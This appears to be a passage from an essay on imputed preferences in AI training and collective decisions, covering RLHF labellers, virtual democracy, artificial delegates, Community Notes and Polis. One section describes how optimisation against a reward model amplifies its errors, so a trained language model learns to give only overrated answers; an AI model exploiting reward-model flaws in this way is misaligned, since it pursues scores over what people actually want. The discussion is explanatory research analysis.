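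Nobody can ask S even once. If she had a settled view about artificial feeding, a prediction of it is right or wrong, though her doctors can't check. If she had never formed a view, an answer from her would not have settled whether the prediction was right, because she might have said the opposite on another day. Her doctors can't tell which is true of her, but they could find out how often competent people change their answers about artificial feeding and give her family that figure along with the prediction.

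## When may imputed preferences train a system or count as votes?

A wrong prediction about S would mostly affect S. If a company trains a chatbot on imputed preferences, those preferences affect everyone who uses it, including people who want something different. A committee that counts predicted votes also binds the members who disagree with the outcome. The people whose preferences someone has filled in may never find out and so never get to correct a mistake. Nobody could ask S, but the company or committee could usually have asked at least some of the people concerned.

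### What a labeller's judgment contributes

Companies that use RLHF rarely explain why a labeller's judgment should affect the model. Besides evidence and authority, Coyne describes a third possible reason, called extension, in which labellers apply the developers' own views to cases the developers have no time to judge. Under extension, developers who think a labeller got a case wrong have no reason to defer to her. OpenAI's researchers described an influential 2022 project this way, writing that "we are aligning to our preferences".

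On the evidence model, developers should look for expert labellers when a judgment concerns a fact, such as the correct dose of a drug. If the judgment concerns what a community thinks, such as which words it finds offensive, they need a representative sample and should expect disagreement.

The authority model depends on who the labellers are. Coyne finds it implausible that a lone labeller has authority, but thinks a randomly chosen, representative group could have it, as a sort of "mini-legislature", if the developers agree to follow its decisions.

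Developers can easily use an imputed preference to extend their own views, since they can check it and discard it if they disagree. It can also be evidence of what a community thinks, provided someone compares the predictions with a random sample of real answers, but it is hard to see how it could carry authority.

Suppose a company invites 1,000 randomly chosen people to decide whether its chatbot should give opinions on contested political questions. Only 400 answer, with 180 in favour and 220 against. The company predicts the other 600 answers, 330 in favour and 270 against, and announces that the public has voted yes by 510 to 490. The combined result may be better evidence of public opinion than the 400 answers alone, because people who don't reply may think differently. But 600 of the 1,000 people did not vote. The company also chose the method of prediction, and a method that switched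 11 predictions from yes to no would have reversed the result.

Coyne does class one method that relies on predictions, jury learning, as an example of the authority model. Developers model every labeller in a dataset, then choose which people or groups should determine a system's output, and in what proportions. Choosing whose views count is a question about authority. But none of the jurors has considered the case, and the developers select both the jury and the model that predicts its verdict, so most of the authority seems to stay with the developers.

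Coyne warns that a company can appear to hand responsibility to experts or the public while keeping most of the control. Imputing preferences makes this easier, because the company can attribute a decision to people who never took part in it.

Coyne recommends that developers use different models for different questions. A company may choose its chatbot's tone itself, so it can use imputed preferences as a guide to what customers like. For offensive language, it can use them to estimate a community's standards. On political controversies, the company needs the public's authority, so it needs answers from real people.

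### Why training magnifies errors

Suppose a chatbot can give any of ten equally good answers, and a reward model overrates five of them by one point and underrates the other five by one point. The errors cancel, so a survey that used these scores to estimate the answers' average quality would get it exactly right. But a language model trained to earn high rewards will learn to give only the five overrated answers.

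Formenti, Agrawal and Garg (2026), in *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?*, explain that optimisation can amplify a preference model's errors instead of averaging them out. A preference model may also be least accurate on answers unlike those people compared, and training can push the language model towards such answers. Something similar happened in the shopping experiment described earlier, where a language model trained on a recommender's scores came to propose far fewer products.

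Developers can't be sure which answers a preference model overrates without asking people, but disagreement between models can be a warning. Formenti and colleagues trained five preference models on separate parts of a dataset and tested them on new comparisons. No people took part, so another language model judged the comparisons. The five models' average prediction matched its judgment 92.0% of the time on the tenth of comparisons where they differed least, and 59.4% of the time on the tenth where they differed most.

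The researchers then trained two language models to search for comparisons of the second kind. One writes an answer, and the other reads it and writes an alternative meant to make the five preference models disagree as much as possible. The first learns to write answers that make this difficult. The share of pairs that both caused strong disagreement and led the preference models to pick the wrong answer rose from 4.4% before training to 9.6% after. The share of all pairs that the preference models got wrong fell from 34.3% to 19.4%. Training therefore led to fewer errors overall, but more that developers could find by checking where the preference models disagree.

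Developers could then ask people about those pairs, which would be a good use of a limited number of questions. Formenti and colleagues have not yet tested whether this makes a preference model more reliable. Asking about those pairs would also miss some errors, because five models that share a false assumption can all produce the same wrong answer.

### Letting predictions vote

In virtual democracy, developers train a model of each voter on her answers to sample questions. When a decision comes up, each model predicts what its voter would choose, and a voting rule combines the predictions. The method is meant for decisions that are too frequent or too urgent for a real vote, and researchers have built trial systems for kidney exchanges and for distributing donated food.

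In *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making*, Chandak, Goel and Peters (2024) tested this kind of aggregation with data from the Moral Machine, a website that asks people which of two groups a self-driving car should injure if it can't avoid both. With only 13 comparisons per respondent, they couldn't model individuals accurately, so they fitted one model for each of 197 countries. They also fitted a combined model to an equal number of answers from every country. They then generated 100 decisions with 100 options each, chosen so that the country models would disagree.

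The result depends heavily on the voting rule. If 51% of voters always agree, a rule that picks the most popular option gives them every decision. Proportional rules give a group that makes up 30% of voters about 30% of the decisions. One such rule, Sequential Phragmén, gives each decision a load of 1, shared by the voters who support the chosen option, and picks the option that leaves its supporters with the lowest running total.

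Suppose seven voters always want one thing and three always want another. Winning the first decision would add 1/7 to the total of each of the seven, or 1/3 to the total of each of the three, so the seven win. They also win the second, which brings their totals to 2/7 each. A third win would bring them to 3/7, which is more than 1/3, so the three win instead. After ten decisions, the seven have won seven times and the three have won three times.

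Balanced training data is not enough to give minorities a proportionate say. In the Moral Machine experiment, the combined model learned from equal amounts of data from each country, but its decisions still mostly favored the largest bloc. They matched the most popular option 84% of the time. Five proportional rules spread satisfaction much more equally between countries.

The experiment can't show whether people would have been satisfied, because the country models supplied both the votes and the measure of satisfaction. A mistake about what a country's people want would distort both unnoticed. Each model also attributes a single ranking to everyone in a country. Chandak and colleagues caution that their results do not show that such models are ready to automate moral decisions.

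In *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, Freedman (2026) proposes a similar vote for chatbots. A language model writes several answers, a jury of personalised reward models ranks them, and a voting rule picks the one to give the user. Each juror applies one person's weights to a set of scores that all the jurors share. Anyone can inspect such a vote, whereas a single reward model combines people's preferences out of sight. Freedman also suggests that a jury may be harder to exploit, because an answer that exploits a flaw in one juror would still need support from the others. But a flaw in a shared score affects every juror that gives that score any weight.

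Freedman's main aim is to keep up with changing values. Developers would ask new people a few of the original questions and fit weights for those people, without changing the shared scores. This takes little work, but as with LoRe, if people come to care about something that the shared scores miss, the jury can't represent it. Freedman has tried the method on simulated people from three centuries and found that the choice of jurors and the voting rule could each change the outcome substantially.

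### Standing in for absent voters

An organisation whose members vote often may want to represent those who miss a vote. *Artificial Delegates Resolve Fairness Issues in Perpetual Voting with Partial Turnout* (Shah, Abels and colleagues, 2025) describes an artificial delegate for each absent member that learns from her own past votes. The delegate's votes are therefore inferred, but not imputed from other people's data.

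Absence can distort the proportional rules. Under the cost-sharing rule, for example, an absent member isn't charged for decisions she would have supported, so she returns with more influence than members who kept attending.

Shah and colleagues ran 100 simulations in which 20 members, 14 from a majority and 6 from a minority, made 50 decisions. Absences generally made the results less fair. Some members waited longer for a decision they approved of, and influence was less equal under most of the proportional rules. When delegates voted for absent members, fairness was typically not significantly different from fairness with full turnout. It stayed fairly stable until members missed more than half the votes, which left the delegates too few votes to learn from.

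These conditions favoured the delegates. The simulated members judged each option by weighing five of its features, with a little random noise, and the delegates assumed that members decide in exactly this way. The members' preferences also never changed, whereas many people in the kidney study changed their answers within days.

Shah and colleagues argue that absence is not consent to whatever the others decide, since many members are absent because of illness or emergencies. But that does not mean absent members have consented to a delegate. If a member appoints one, knows how it works and can overrule it, she has used her own authority, much like the shopper who lets an agent buy her groceries. An organisation that assigns delegates without asking may cast a vote on behalf of someone who stayed away in protest.

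### Reading ratings across a divide

Community Notes, on the social media platform X, uses a model of people's preferences to decide what everyone sees. Users write notes that correct or add context to misleading posts, and other users rate each note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, gives the formula for predicting user u's rating of note n:

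r̂ᵤₙ = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ

Here μ is a constant, iᵤ is how generously the user rates, and iₙ is how helpful the note is regardless of viewpoint. The last term multiplies the user's viewpoint fᵤ by the note's viewpoint fₙ, so it is positive when the two are on the same side and negative when they are on opposite sides.

This is Koren and colleagues' film model with a single dimension of taste, including the penalty on large numbers. A film site uses the product of viewpoints to find films that suit each person. Community Notes separates out that product and decides whether to show a note mainly by the note term, iₙ. To be shown, a note needs an iₙ of at least 0.40, a viewpoint fₙ between −0.5 and 0.5, and a pass on some further checks.

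Suppose users have viewpoints of −1 or 1 and their usual rating, μ + iᵤ, is 0.3. Both sides give the first note 0.8 on average. Its note term is 0.5 and its viewpoint is 0, so it can be published. One side gives the second note 1.0 and the other gives it 0.2. If we ignore the penalty, its note term is 0.3 and its viewpoint is 0.4 towards the side that likes it, so the system does not publish it. The system still would not publish it if 90% of the ratings came from that side, even though its average rating would then be 0.92, higher than the first note's.

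The penalty makes it harder for notes with few ratings to reach the required score of 0.40. According to Laprevotte, it works as if every note began with about nine extra ratings at users' usual level. A note that people rate 0.5 above their usual level, after allowing for viewpoint, therefore needs 36 ratings to reach 0.40. X publishes about 9% of notes. In Laprevotte's reconstruction of the system, about a third of the notes that failed only the 0.40 test had strong enough average support but too few ratings.

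Community Notes counts only ratings that people gave, not predicted ones. It infers raters' viewpoints to interpret those ratings, which is a more modest use of inference than casting votes for people. The stakes are also lower because a published note appears beneath the post without removing it.

But a single line may be too simple to describe people's viewpoints. In *Two Fault Lines*, Andreou and Sirivianos (2026) refitted the model to 212.9 million ratings and found a second dimension, largely independent of left and right, which they interpret as trust in institutions. If two users have the same politics but disagree about whether to trust health agencies, a note they both find helpful has bridged a disagreement that the system can't detect.

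Andreou and Sirivianos looked at notes that had at least 100 ratings and barely divided people politically. X had published 71.5% of those that also caused the least disagreement on the second dimension, but only 11.7% of those that caused the most. Some of the unpublished notes may have been less helpful, since their note terms were low whether the model used one dimension or two. The ratings can't determine whether a note should have to bridge both divides, so the system's designers have to decide.

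### Asking instead of filling in

Polis, a platform for public consultations, has a similar shortage of answers. Participants submit comments and vote on one another's. In a discussion of ride-sharing rules in Taiwan, they submitted 197 comments, but each person voted on only about 11. To map opinion, Polis replaces each missing vote with the comment's average vote. Grossi (2026), in *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation*, suggests this may be undemocratic because it attributes attitudes to participants who never agreed to them.

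*Representation with Incomplete Votes* (Halpern, Kehne and colleagues, 2022) presents a method for choosing a few representative comments without filling in anyone's missing votes. The method starts with any k comments, shows them to new participants along with some of the other comments, and uses the participants' votes to estimate whether a swap would raise the set's score. Each participant adds 1 to the score for the first comment in the set that they approve, 1/2 for the second, 1/3 for the third, and so on, so a comment counts for more when it appeals to people who approve of nothing else in the set. The method repeats this with new participants until no other comment would add enough to the score.

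Halpern and colleagues prove that the final set represents every large enough group whose members agree, with a probability that the organisers can set as high as they like short of certainty. Suppose there are 1,000 participants and ten places. If 200 people all approve the same two comments, at least one of them must approve at least two of the ten chosen. If 300 people all approve the same two, they must approve at least two of the ten on average. Nobody has to identify the groups in advance.

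In the worst case, the guarantee needs an enormous number of participants. For 200 comments, five places, 20 votes per person and 95% confidence, the formula allows for up to 4.3 billion sets of votes. Adapting the questions still helps a great deal, because doubling the comments then only slightly more than doubles this limit if the number of places is fixed. If all questions are fixed in advance, Halpern and colleagues show that the number of participants needed can grow at least as fast as the eleventh power of the number of comments, so doubling the comments could multiply it by about 2,000.

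Real discussions may be much easier than the worst case. Halpern and colleagues tested an improved version of the method, which reuses earlier votes and shows promising comments more often, on 13 Polis discussions with 87 to 1,000 participants. In 83% of their tests, the chosen set met a condition sufficient for fair representation. The tests required votes on comments that participants had never seen, so the researchers filled these in by matrix factorisation. The evidence that the method works in practice therefore depends on imputation, even though a live version would not.

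The method still infers from the people who voted on a comment to everyone else, but it only estimates how many people approve and never assigns a vote to someone who did not cast one. Halpern and colleagues considered filling in the missing votes before counting, but think this is unlikely to give guarantees like theirs.

### Standards in place of preferences

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that developers should align an AI system with standards appropriate to its role, such as being a good assistant, instead of training it on preferences. They think everyone with a stake in the system should negotiate and agree on those standards. For example, people might agree that an assistant should not flatter its users, even though many users would choose the flattering answer in a side-by-side comparison.

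Judging answers against a standard avoids one kind of imputation, since developers no longer have to predict which answer each person would like. It also separates whether an answer meets the standard from which answer the judge prefers overall, which ordinary comparisons mix together. People can read a standard and object to it, which is difficult with millions of imputed preferences.

But a company can't negotiate with everyone its chatbot affects. It could rely on what they would agree to, but then it needs a theory of hypothetical agreement, and Dworkin's objection to hypothetical contracts applies. If it relies on representatives instead, it has to explain why those people may speak for the rest. Collective Constitutional AI, which Coyne describes, takes the second approach by having an outside body, chosen for instance because it is representative, write the principles.

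Someone also has to apply the standards to conversations nobody foresaw. In Constitutional AI, a language model does this, using patterns in its training data to interpret words such as "harmful". Its interpretation may differ from what people had in mind when they agreed to the principle, and they will rarely see the cases. With standards, therefore, much of the imputation concerns what people meant by their agreement rather than what they like. This is still an improvement, because people did make the agreement, and they could review a sample of the results and revise the wording.

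### What each view would require

A defender of the choice view can accept imputation, but she would want developers to show that their predictions match what people choose when they understand the options, including people outside the training data. She would still need an argument that a company ought to satisfy those preferences.

A defender of the prediction view would want the system to predict each person's wishes accurately, because being right on average is not a way of respecting someone whose wishes the system gets wrong. A single chatbot that gives everyone the same answer can't treat people with conflicting wishes as each would want. The defender would therefore prefer personalised systems where they work, and would want to know whether the errors mostly affect a minority.

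On the consent view, whether imputed preferences may train a system or count as votes depends on whose decision it is. A company may choose its chatbot's tone without polling the public. But if a decision belongs to an organisation's members or to citizens, they or a body they have authorised must agree to let predictions count, and must be able to withdraw that agreement. Even a perfect forecast that they would agree is not enough, because it does not give them the final say.

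On the construction view, developers must first establish that people have a preference to impute. They could repeat and reword their questions, as Ghafouri and colleagues suggest, and impute nothing where people have no settled view. They would also have to limit how far the finished system changes what its users want, particularly if they plan to train the next version on those users' choices.

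All four views would support asking a random sample of the people concerned before an important decision, though for different reasons. On the choice and prediction views, the answers test the forecasts. On the consent view, they also give people a say. On the construction view, people need balanced information and time to think, because they may be forming their preferences as they answer.

None of the four views would allow the company in our example to announce a public vote of 510 to 490. The company should report that 180 people voted in favour and 220 against, and publish its forecast for the other 600 separately. A defender of the prediction view could then let the forecast decide the question if it were accurate enough, while a defender of the consent view would go back and ask the 600.
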